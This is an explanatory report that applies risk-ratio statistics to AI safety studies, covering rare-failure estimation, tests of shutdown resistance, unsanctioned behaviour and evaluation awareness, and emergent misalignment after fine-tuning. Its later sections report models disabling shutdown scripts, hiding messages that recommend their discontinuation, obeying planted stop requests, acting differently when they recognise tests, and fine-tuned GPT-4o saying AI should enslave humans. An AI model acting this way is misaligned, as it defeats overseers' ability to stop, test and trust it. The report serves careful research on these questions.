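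## Rare language model outputs: estimating the probability of a failure

Suppose developers run the agent from the first section 1,000 times, and it deletes the failing tests in 12 runs. They then run a version without the suspected goal 1,000 times, and it never deletes them. They estimate p1 as 0.012 and p0 as zero, so the estimated risk ratio is infinite, as it was in some fits to the Pacific Northwest heatwave.

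As with the simulated Julys, a count of zero still sets an upper limit on p0. The probability of 1,000 runs without a failure is:

(1 − p0)^1000

This probability is at least 5% only if p0 is below about 0.003. At 95% confidence, the risk ratio is therefore at least 0.012/0.003, or 4, and FAR is at least 0.75. These bounds ignore the error in p1. Allowing for chance in both counts, as in the July example, lowers the bound on the ratio to 3.5.

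After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on p0 is roughly 3/n. Showing that p0 is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, which few developers could afford for a long task. Even with the suspected cause present, the failure may be too rare to count in tests, yet still happen every day in a system with millions of users.

### Rare prompts and rare responses

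A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt always gets the same response, but the response varies if the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

A failure can therefore be rare because few prompts trigger it or because a given prompt triggers it only occasionally. The overall probability combines the two:

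P(failure) = average over prompts of P(failure, given the prompt)

A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 could mean that one prompt in 10,000 always produces the failure, or that every prompt produces it once in 10,000 responses. Someone who tests 300 prompts many times each would probably miss the failure if only one prompt in 10,000 causes it, but find it if every prompt can.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most probable token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it drew tokens at random, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 attempts. For Qwen2.5 7B, the two figures were 1.6% and 64%, so a test with one response per request would have rated the two models equally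 safe.

Another language model judged which responses were harmful, and even rare mistakes by the judge add up over so many attempts. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests even if every response were safe.

### Sampling where failures are common

*Importance sampling* draws samples from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. If a sample x has probability p(x) in the original distribution and q(x) in the new one, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) failures:

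estimate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failures among n samples

For example, suppose a prompt has only one harmful response, with a probability of one in a million under the model and one in 100 under an altered version. In 1,000 samples from the altered version, the response appears about ten times. Each appearance counts as 0.0001 of a failure, so the estimate is 10 × 0.0001/1,000, which is one in a million.

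The estimate is correct on average, but a typical estimate can be far too low. Suppose a second harmful response has a probability of nine in a million under the model, but the altered version produces it only once in 100 million samples. The true total is ten in a million, but 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss the second response and give an estimate of one in a million. If it does appear, which is very unlikely, it counts as 900 failures and pushes the estimate to about 0.9.

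### The first benchmark

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets out the general problem for language models and compares several methods. The event was that a model output a particular target token, and its probability was taken over random prompts. The three models tested were very small and always picked the most probable token. The prompts were random strings of tokens drawn from eight distributions, such as one resembling English words and another resembling computer code.

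They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts from each distribution to find the true probabilities. They chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to estimate such probabilities by simple counting.

Two of the methods used importance sampling over prompts. One treated each position separately and sampled tokens that favoured the target more often. The other changed a prompt one token at a time, using the model's response to the whole prompt, so it could find combinations of tokens that mattered.

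The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a prompt that causes the event. As a model reads a prompt it computes lists of numbers called *activations*, and the last list determines how strongly it favours each next token. The better of two extrapolation methods, *quadratic logit decomposition*, works as follows:

1. Record the last activations for a sample of random prompts.
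2. Split each list into two parts, chosen so that the parts are uncorrelated across prompts.
3. Combine every first part with every second part. With 65,536 prompts, this would give about 4.3 billion artificial activations.
4. Calculate the fraction of these that would produce the target token.

The method assumes that the two parts are independent, not just uncorrelated. The other extrapolation method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and did barely better than guessing the same probability for every target.

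Importance sampling was the most accurate approach overall. The version that changes each position separately worked better in the smaller models, and the version that changes whole prompts worked better in the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

Wu and Hilton still saw a need for methods that do not search for failures. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function give a chosen output. Importance sampling would therefore estimate that output's probability as zero, although treating the outputs as random immediately gives the right value. A model that misbehaved only after seeing a secret password would be similarly hard to test by searching.

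### Splitting a rare event into stages

A probability of one in 100 million is hard to estimate directly, but it is about the product of 20 successive probabilities of 0.4. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu (2026), applies this idea to activations. The method starts with 2,000 activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's first choice. It keeps the highest-scoring 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats these steps until the target is the first choice. Multiplying the fractions kept at each stage gives the estimate.

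The random moves follow a distribution fitted to real activations, so a poor fit in the tails makes the estimate wrong. Some of the activations these moves produce may not correspond to any possible prompt.

On the 2024 benchmark, when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was the most accurate for two of the three models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition for the third. Importance sampling was less accurate because it often found no prompt that produced the target and returned zero. In 2024, Wu and Hilton had replaced these zeros by adjusting every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, but Parulekar and Liu point out that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved its results.

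Even the benchmark's true probabilities are uncertain for the rarest targets. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so the estimate of its probability has a standard error of about 48%.

### How to score an estimate

Ordinary squared error is of little use here. An estimate of one in a million for an event with a probability of one in a billion is 1,000 times too high, yet its squared error is tiny. The 2024 benchmark used the *Itakura–Saito loss*:

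loss = true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The loss therefore penalizes missing a danger more than raising a false alarm, but it becomes infinite if the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu propose a more general loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates.

Both are *proper* losses, meaning that an estimator does best on average by reporting its actual expectation. Suppose an event's probability is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The chance that the event happens is the average of the two, about five in a million. Squared error on a logarithmic scale is not proper, and an estimator that minimised it would report one in ten million, which is 50 times too low.

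The new loss keeps this advantage only at some settings. Parulekar and Liu weight each loss according to the true probability so that a tenfold error counts about equally at every level of rarity. An exactly correct estimate still scores best. But with the setting that treats overestimates and underestimates alike, when the true probability is uncertain, an estimator would again do best by reporting one in ten million. The setting that corresponds to the Itakura–Saito loss needs no weights and avoids this problem.

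The choice of loss also changed the ranking. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, so it beat the staged method when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. That bias may suit a safety audit, but it is a drawback when the estimate goes into a risk ratio.

### Estimating rare responses to one prompt

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to responses instead of prompts. They altered each model's activations to make harmful responses more likely, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless questions. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

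The comparison cannot check the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. It left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary samples was harmful, although the probability of a harmful response to such a request could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If an altered model misses some kinds of harmful response, the estimates will be too low, and 10,000 ordinary samples would not reveal the error.

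*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, by Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), tests much rarer events. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, and penalize it at each token for departing from the original model. The penalty becomes stronger when a few samples start to dominate the estimate. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, the training needs no examples of the event, but it needs some measure of progress towards the event.

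Most of their 319 events were simple, such as a particular token appearing in the next 50. This let them use the model's next-token probabilities to calculate accurate reference probabilities as low as about one in a billion. Estimating a probability that low by counting, with a standard error of 10% of its value, would take about 100 billion runs.

For events in GPT-2 Small with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to bring 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Even with the training of the copy included, the method used over 900 times less computing. For a more common event, with a probability of 0.0026, the training made the method use about 60 times as much computing as ordinary sampling. The results are strong evidence that the method works for simple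 events in small models, but an agent's failure over thousands of tokens would be a much harder test.

Yang and colleagues measured error on a logarithmic scale rather than with a proper loss, because a few extreme overestimates can dominate other measures. This is sensible for risk ratios, since a tenfold error in p1 or p0 changes the ratio by the same factor. But errors of that size in both estimates leave the ratio very uncertain. If each estimate is within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time, and the errors are independent and normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, 95% of estimated ratios will be within a factor of about 26 of the truth. We could then learn almost nothing from an estimated ratio of 4, but an estimate of 1,000 would still suggest a ratio of at least about 39 and a FAR of at least 0.97.

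### Forecasting failures in a large deployment

A developer may test 1,000 prompts before releasing a model that will receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the highest failure probability among many prompts from the results for a few. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They converted each prompt's failure probability p into a score:

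score = −ln(−ln p)

They assumed that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution. The logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a given score then falls in a straight line as the score rises, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the expected highest score by about the same amount. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it.

For example, suppose the highest score is about −2.5 among 100 prompts and −2.0 among 1,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of 0.000005 and 0.0006. The line predicts −1.5 among 10,000 prompts and −1.0 among 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.011 and 0.066. The worst prompt in a large deployment could therefore be far more likely to produce a failure than any in the test.

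The team tested this with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The Gumbel forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. About 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the rest must have been very far off. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell-curve forecasts 72% of the time.

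Most of these tests used the probability of one exact harmful answer, which takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses and looked for a key word, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Errors were also small when the models answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but such answers may not predict what an agent would do.

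The forecasts depend on just ten prompts, so chance strongly affects them. The longest extrapolation of the worst prompt covered a factor of 900. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of prompts, but nobody has tested that.

The risk ratio is smaller for "at least one failure" in a large deployment than for a failure in a single run, as with hot summers over 200 years. Suppose a suspected goal raises the probability of failure in each run from one in a million to one in 100,000. For a single run, the risk ratio is 10 and FAR is 0.9. Over a million independent runs, the probability of at least one failure rises from 0.63 to nearly 1, so the ratio is 1.6 and FAR is 0.37.

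### When an automated judge defines the event

Wu and Hilton suggest defining a complex event, such as code containing a bug, by using a second model to classify the output. That model's classifications then define the event, so its errors affect both probabilities in the risk ratio.

Suppose the true values are p1 = 0.001 and p0 = 0.00001, a ratio of 100. A judge that wrongly flags one good response in 10,000 adds about 0.0001 to both, and the ratio falls to 10. If the judge misses half the failures in both conditions, both probabilities halve and the ratio stays at 100. The ratio changes if the judge misses a larger share of failures in one condition than in the other. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that a judge misses. If a model hid its failures because of the suspected goal, p1 would look too small and the goal would look less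 important than it is.

### When the prompts change

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each. The new versions meant much the same, but some changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 0.19. That was the most harmful of the 25 versions, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording. If developers remove a suspected cause by editing the prompt, the new wording alone could change the failure rate. Averaging over many wordings, both with and without the suspected cause, would reduce this problem.

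The risk ratio also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 ordinary tasks, with or without a suspected goal. In tasks where the goal is relevant, it fails half the time with the goal and once in 1,000 without it. The ratio is 1.05 if such tasks make up 1 in 10,000 of the test, but 51 for the same model if they make up 1 in 10 after release.

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test prompts and later prompts came from the same distribution, but acknowledged that users may adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast of the highest failure probability and found it reliable on held-out prompts. But they split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request would have appeared in both the held-out prompts and those used to make the forecast. Their result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings more than for new kinds of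 request.

### When the estimator errs differently in each condition

If an estimator gives twice the true value for both p1 and p0, their ratio is still correct. The available methods are unlikely to be off by the same factor for both, because their errors depend on how rare the event is, and p0 is usually smaller than p1.

Quadratic logit decomposition overestimates the probabilities of the rarest events most, according to Parulekar and Liu. If it doubled a p1 of one in 100,000 and multiplied a p0 of one in 100 million by 20, a true ratio of 1,000 would appear to be 100. Importance sampling tends to underestimate probabilities instead. If it finds some failures with the goal present but none without it, the estimated ratio is infinite even if the true ratio is small.

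The altered model used for sampling can cause the same error. Developers might design it around failures they have already seen in the model with the suspected goal. A model without the goal may fail in other ways, such as deleting tests by accident while tidying up files, and the samples would miss those failures. The estimate of p0 would be too low, and developers would blame the goal for failures that would have happened without it. It would be safer to design the altered model separately for each condition, and to check both estimates against ordinary counts on a version of the task where failures are common.

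## Shutdown resistance and unsanctioned behaviour: changing the model's situation

It is hard to remove a suspected goal from a language model without changing anything else, but easy to change the model's situation. If a model disables a shutdown script to keep itself running, it should do so less often when disabling the script would not prevent the shutdown. Researchers can run the model in both situations and treat the two failure rates as p1 and p0. This comparison removes a feature of the situation, so they still have to work out whether the suspected goal explains the change in the failure rate.

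### A maths test with a shutdown notice

In *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported that some models interfered with their own shutdown while solving maths problems. As Thorstad describes the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), thirteen models fetched the problems one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a notice warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

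The researchers then added an instruction to allow shutdown. Resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when it was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt contains standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's messages.

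In July 2025 Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested three leading models in a similar environment. They suspected that the models resisted shutdown because two instructions conflicted and it was unclear which had priority. When the researchers made clear that shutdown had priority, and that complying meant running the command again, resistance disappeared. It stayed at zero when they added that the current model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. Resistance also disappeared under the original instructions if the shutdown request came after the model had submitted its answers.

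Schlatter's team replied that it had never claimed to have found a survival drive and agreed that the models resisted largely to finish the task. It also pointed out that firm wording had not eliminated resistance in every model it tested.

### What the drop says about a survival drive

Omitting an instruction to allow shutdown multiplied o3's risk of resistance by 44 to 48, which gives a FAR of about 0.98. For Grok 4, the risk ratio is only 1.2 to 1.3 and the FAR is about 0.2.

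o3's resistance may have needed both a survival drive and an unclear instruction, just as the house fire needed both a match and oxygen. Each would then have a FAR close to 1, so we can't conclude from the drop that a survival drive accounts for at most 2% of the resistance. The drop does show that any such drive was usually weaker than o3's tendency to follow a clear instruction.

The DeepMind variations are more informative, because a survival drive and a wish to finish the task would produce different results. The threat of being wiped should increase resistance in a model that wants to survive. Resistance was zero with and without the threat, so the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. The clear instruction may have suppressed a survival drive in both cases. Moving the shutdown to the end of the task avoids this problem, because it removes the unfinished work without adding a firmer instruction.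 The models then complied, which is fairly good evidence that they had been trying to finish the maths.

Thorstad considers the original study weak evidence for catastrophic risk. It covers one task in which resistance does no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained after the instruction was added came from Grok 4. But the concern rests on the *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that staying in operation helps with a wide range of goals. An agent with no innate survival drive may therefore avoid shutdown simply because it has something left to do. Resisting shutdown to finish a maths test would fit that thesis.

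The source of the goal matters for attribution. A user can delete a goal they typed into the prompt, but a learned goal would remain and could affect the model's behaviour even when nobody had mentioned it.

### When a model doubts who is asking

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models by inserting stop requests into recorded programming sessions. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions with real developers. These rates are not comparable with those for the maths test, because they include cases where a model simply carried on working or asked for a delay.

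In a smaller set of runs without the signature check, non-compliance on the second benchmark rose from 11.7% to 47.5% in Qwen 3.8 27B, a risk ratio of 4.1, and from zero to 23% in Claude Fable 5. It fell slightly in DeepSeek V4 Pro. Refusing an unsigned request can be sensible because it may be fake, and a model that obeys anyone's stop request will look safe in a test that counts only refusals. When Biyani and colleagues planted fake stop requests in files and query results that the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, while Qwen obeyed none.

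Doubt about the sender does not explain all the non-compliance, because 61% of the non-compliant responses in developer sessions came after the model had confirmed the signature. Some models wrote that the task came first. In developer sessions, non-compliance was 2.7% for a plain request to stop and 0.3% for a notice that the task had been cancelled, a ratio of 9. The cancellation notice also had the lowest rate on both benchmarks. This again suggests that models continue in order to finish the task, although the requests differ in other ways.

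### Twelve factors, varied at random

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) report a much broader study, run at the UK AI Security Institute, with research questions and analysis registered in advance. They argue that comparing rates between situations reveals more than a single rate can. For example, if a new model interferes with shutdown less often than an old one, it may have a weaker tendency to preserve itself, or a weaker tendency to interfere with any process that people have set up. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing how often the model interferes when doing so would change the outcome and when it would not.

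The study covers 628,653 runs of 23 models in 11 simulated environments. In each environment, the model has an opportunity for *unsanctioned behaviour*, meaning acting on its own initiative against norms or people's intentions. For example, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. Another language model judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

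Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 factors. Six are *strategic*, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal:

- whether the instructions give the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want
- whether someone plans to replace or restrict an AI
- whether people will review the model's actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
- whether the model's written reasoning is private

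The non-strategic factors include instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date. The researchers randomised each factor independently. This makes the factors exogenous, like greenhouse gas levels in a climate model, so a difference in rates within an environment is caused by the factor.

### Odds ratios and risk ratios

The study reports odds ratios instead of risk ratios. If an event has probability p, its *odds* are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The *odds ratio* is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in the other:

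odds ratio = [p1/(1 − p1)] / [p0/(1 − p0)] = risk ratio × (1 − p0)/(1 − p1)

When both probabilities are small, the last fraction is close to 1 and the two ratios nearly agree. They separate as the event becomes more common:

| Change in rate | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 33.3% to 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 96% to 98% | 2.0 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

*Key Measures in Epidemiology* gives a rule of thumb that the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when both risks are below 10%. A rise from 5% to 10%, for example, has a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.1. *A simple method for estimating relative risk using logistic regression* warns that reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio exaggerates the effect when the outcome is common.

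Järviniemi and colleagues had a good reason to use odds ratios. Rates of unsanctioned behaviour ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model and environment. A factor cannot double a rate that is already 60%, so no single risk ratio could describe its effect everywhere. An odds ratio has no such ceiling. It also suits *logistic regression*, in which each factor adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds:

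ln(odds) = b + c1 + c2 + … + c12

Here b is the baseline for a particular model and environment, and c1 to c12 are the factors' contributions at their current settings. If changing a factor's setting raises its contribution by 0.69, the odds double.

To calculate FAR, we have to convert the odds ratio back, which requires p0:

risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p0 + odds ratio × p0)

Putting the odds ratio into the FAR formula would give 0.5 for every row of the table. But unsanctioned behaviour occurred in 21% of all runs, and in about half the runs of two environments, which is common enough for the odds ratio to differ materially from the risk ratio. The difference is even larger in the maths test, where the first instruction to allow shutdown cut Grok 4's odds of resisting by a factor of between 2.9 and 7.4 but prevented only about a fifth of the resistance.

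The regression also gives a finite answer when a model never misbehaves, because it combines the data with a *prior*, a distribution chosen in advance. For a factor with two settings, the prior puts 95% probability on an odds ratio between 1/16 and 16. When a model rarely or never misbehaves, the estimate mostly reflects the prior. GPT-5, for example, misbehaved in only one of the 11 environments. Järviniemi and colleagues left six models out of their main comparison because the evidence on them was too limited.

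### Do models misbehave strategically?

Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the 12 factors could explain, with most models between 30% and 70%. This share is a Shapley value, based on how much the strategic factors improved the regression's fit.

The strategic share describes how well the factors predict behaviour. It does not mean that half of the unsanctioned behaviour was strategic, and it would probably change with different factors or stronger wording. Järviniemi and colleagues were unsure how to interpret it, and they found no clear trend in it as models became more capable.

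A goal instruction and a goal conflict had some of the largest effects. They made unsanctioned behaviour more likely in 92% of the cases with a clear effect and less likely in the rest, so monotonicity cannot hold everywhere. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects.

More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of that evidence comes from one environment. In it, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and in some versions the assistant's assigned goal conflicts with the company's direction. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user to confirm instead of sending it, which counted as unsanctioned because time was short.

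In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that its instructions told it to protect the company's interests and that the email might cost the company a $50 million partnership. The failure depends on the goal conflict, but checking with the user before a costly step hardly suggests a hidden aim. When Järviniemi and colleagues excluded this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller in the more capable half of the models.

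Whether the action would work had little effect on how often models misbehaved. In some runs, for example, the user was due to meet the recipient of an email later that day, so withholding the email would not have kept the information from the recipient. A model that misbehaved to bring about a particular outcome should do so less often in such cases. Järviniemi and colleagues regard the small effect as some evidence that models respond more to the salient parts of the story than to consequences. The models may also have missed the clue, since a calendar entry is easier to overlook than several paragraphs about a conflict.

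### Tuning a scenario until the model misbehaves

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments, so they revised the environments until they saw some. This creates a risk of *circular analysis*, or "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it.

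Suppose researchers write a scenario in which a company plans to replace the model. One wording in ten happens to make the model misbehave in 20% of runs, the other nine never do, and the threat itself has no effect. The researchers try different wordings until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat, which means rewriting several paragraphs, and this amounts to drawing a new wording at random. The expected rate is now:

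0.1 × 20% = 2%

The threat appears to have a risk ratio of 10 and a FAR of 0.9, although it had no effect. Any other rewrite as extensive as this one would have appeared to matter just as much. Running the two versions more often would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong ratio. This kind of tuning raises p1 directly, unlike choosing to study a flood because it was deadly.

To limit the problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on random combinations of the 12 factors and on randomly chosen models. They kept revisions that raised the average rate across the combinations, so the tuning favoured one version less than in the example.

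Some bias may remain, because they did not sample every setting equally often. For instance, the unsanctioned action would work in 85% of runs, and 75% of runs contained a goal conflict. Revisions would therefore tend to suit those settings, which would exaggerate both effects. This strengthens the finding that whether the action would work had a small effect, and somewhat weakens the finding that goal conflict had a large one.

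The precautions make comparisons within the environments fairer, but researchers adjusted those environments to produce misbehaviour, and the same factors may have different effects in ordinary use.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. A model that recognises a test might behave well because people are watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

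These models answered a direct question, so their answers do not show how often they wonder about tests unprompted. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for suspicions of being tested and found them in 30% of the Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts they checked, with a range of 2% to 69% depending on the environment. In most of the transcripts with such suspicions, the model only considered that it might be in a test. Li and colleagues regard stated suspicion as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

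If recognition were equally common in both conditions and simply stopped all misbehaviour, it would lower p1 and p0 by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that a goal conflict itself makes the Claude 4.5 models more suspicious, with an odds ratio of up to about 2. Suppose a model recognises 40% of tests with a conflict and 25% without one, which is an odds ratio of 2. Two invented cases show what could happen:

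- In real use, the conflict raises misbehaviour from 2% to 10%. The model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so the measured rates are 1.5% and 6%. The true ratio of 5 appears as 4.
- In real use, the conflict has no effect and the rate is always 2%. The model treats a recognised test as a game and misbehaves in 30% of them. The measured rates are 9% and 13.2%, so a true ratio of 1 appears as about 1.5.

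The errors in the ratios are modest, but in the second case the rates are 4.5 and 6.6 times too high. The ratio could be much further off if models recognised nearly every test, because it might then reflect only how they behave in tests. As with the overconfident climate ensembles, more runs would not correct this error. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each category of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

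The evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Järviniemi and colleagues could not settle the question with their data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested. It also describes researchers who trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model under evaluation appeared to recognise the test.

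Researchers can reduce the problem by making tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, signs of evaluation awareness appeared in simulated deployments at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. Biyani and colleagues found that their tests were harder for outside judges to recognise when built from developers' sessions instead of benchmarks.

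Some suspicion would arise in real use too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial environment. If users give a model the same odd-looking tasks, it will probably become suspicious about as often as it does in the test, so the test remains a reasonable guide to its behaviour. Suspicion caused by fake companies and email addresses would not arise in real use, so it can distort the ratio.

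## Models trained to misbehave: comparing training conditions

To find out which part of a model's training made it misbehave, researchers train copies of the model in different ways and compare their failure rates. Changing the model's situation can't show this, because its training stays the same. A copy deliberately trained to misbehave in a particular way is called a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reason for building one: when misbehaviour arises naturally, researchers often don't know its source and can't easily control for other factors.

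### Insecure code and the wish to enslave humans

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also wrote that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider a hitman. Betley and colleagues, who first reported the result in a 2025 preprint, call this spread from a narrow task to unrelated topics *emergent misalignment*.

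They compared the model with the original GPT-4o and with several differently trained copies, using eight open-ended questions:

| Condition | Training examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | None added | 0% |
| Insecure code | 6,000 requests answered with flawed code | 20% |
| Secure code | 6,000 requests answered with sound code | No similar misalignment |
| Insecure code on request | The same flawed code, but the user asks for it, for example to teach a class | No similar misalignment |
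| Jailbroken | Harmful requests answered with compliance | No similar misalignment |

The estimated risk ratio between the insecure model and the original is infinite, but a count of zero again gives only a lower bound. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), each model answered the same eight questions 30 times. If none of 240 such answers were misaligned, p0 could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. If we take the 20% as exact, the ratio would be at least 16 and FAR at least 0.94.

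The 20% also depends on the cutoffs for alignment and coherence. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. It also scored coherence, and the researchers dropped answers below 50. If they dropped 200 of 1,000 answers as incoherent and 160 of the remaining 800 were misaligned, the reported rate would be 20%, although those 160 were only 16% of all answers. Training can change how many answers are incoherent, so the filter may remove different shares of answers in different conditions.

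The choice of questions matters more. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing which gave interesting answers. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. If the original model never misbehaves on those either, the estimated FAR is 1 for both sets, even though the increase in the probability of a misaligned answer is less than a third as large on the fixed set. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues reply that the exact size of the effect matters little, because they wanted to show that it exists. That is a fair reply for a paper reporting a discovery, but estimating a risk ratio requires a better sample of questions.

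### The untreated model and the matched fine-tune

The original GPT-4o and the copy trained on secure code are both reasonable controls, but they measure different effects. Suppose that the insecure model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time and that the controls have these invented rates:

| Control | p0 | Risk ratio | FAR | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1% | 200 | 0.995 | All of the fine-tuning |
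| Secure code | 2% | 10 | 0.90 | The security flaws |
| Insecure code on request | 5% | 4 | 0.75 | The lack of an innocent reason for the flaws |

A company deciding whether to fine-tune at all should use the original model as its control. To attribute misbehavior to the flaws in the insecure code, a researcher needs to compare against the copy trained on secure code, which had the same amount of training on the same kind of task. Schreiber and Goldstein use the secure-code copy because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment, and they found some weakening after training on secure code.

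*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs nearly all its harmful training sets with harmless controls that use the same prompts, and these controls produced little misalignment. Only the secure code control used different prompts from its harmful counterpart, insecure code. In one model, Ministral 3 14B, training on secure code shifted behaviour by 0.275 on the benchmark's scale, while no other control shifted it by more than 0.090. Part of the apparent effect of insecure code in that model may therefore come from training on code in general.

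The copy trained on requested insecure code has attracted the most interest, because the code is the same and only the user's request differs. Betley and colleagues infer that the model generalises from the intent behind the code, which is malicious when the flaws are supplied secretly but not when they are supplied to a teacher. One of the journal's referees offered a simpler explanation, that the harmless request is a strong cue that keeps the flawed code from affecting other behaviour, and the comparison of rates fits both explanations.

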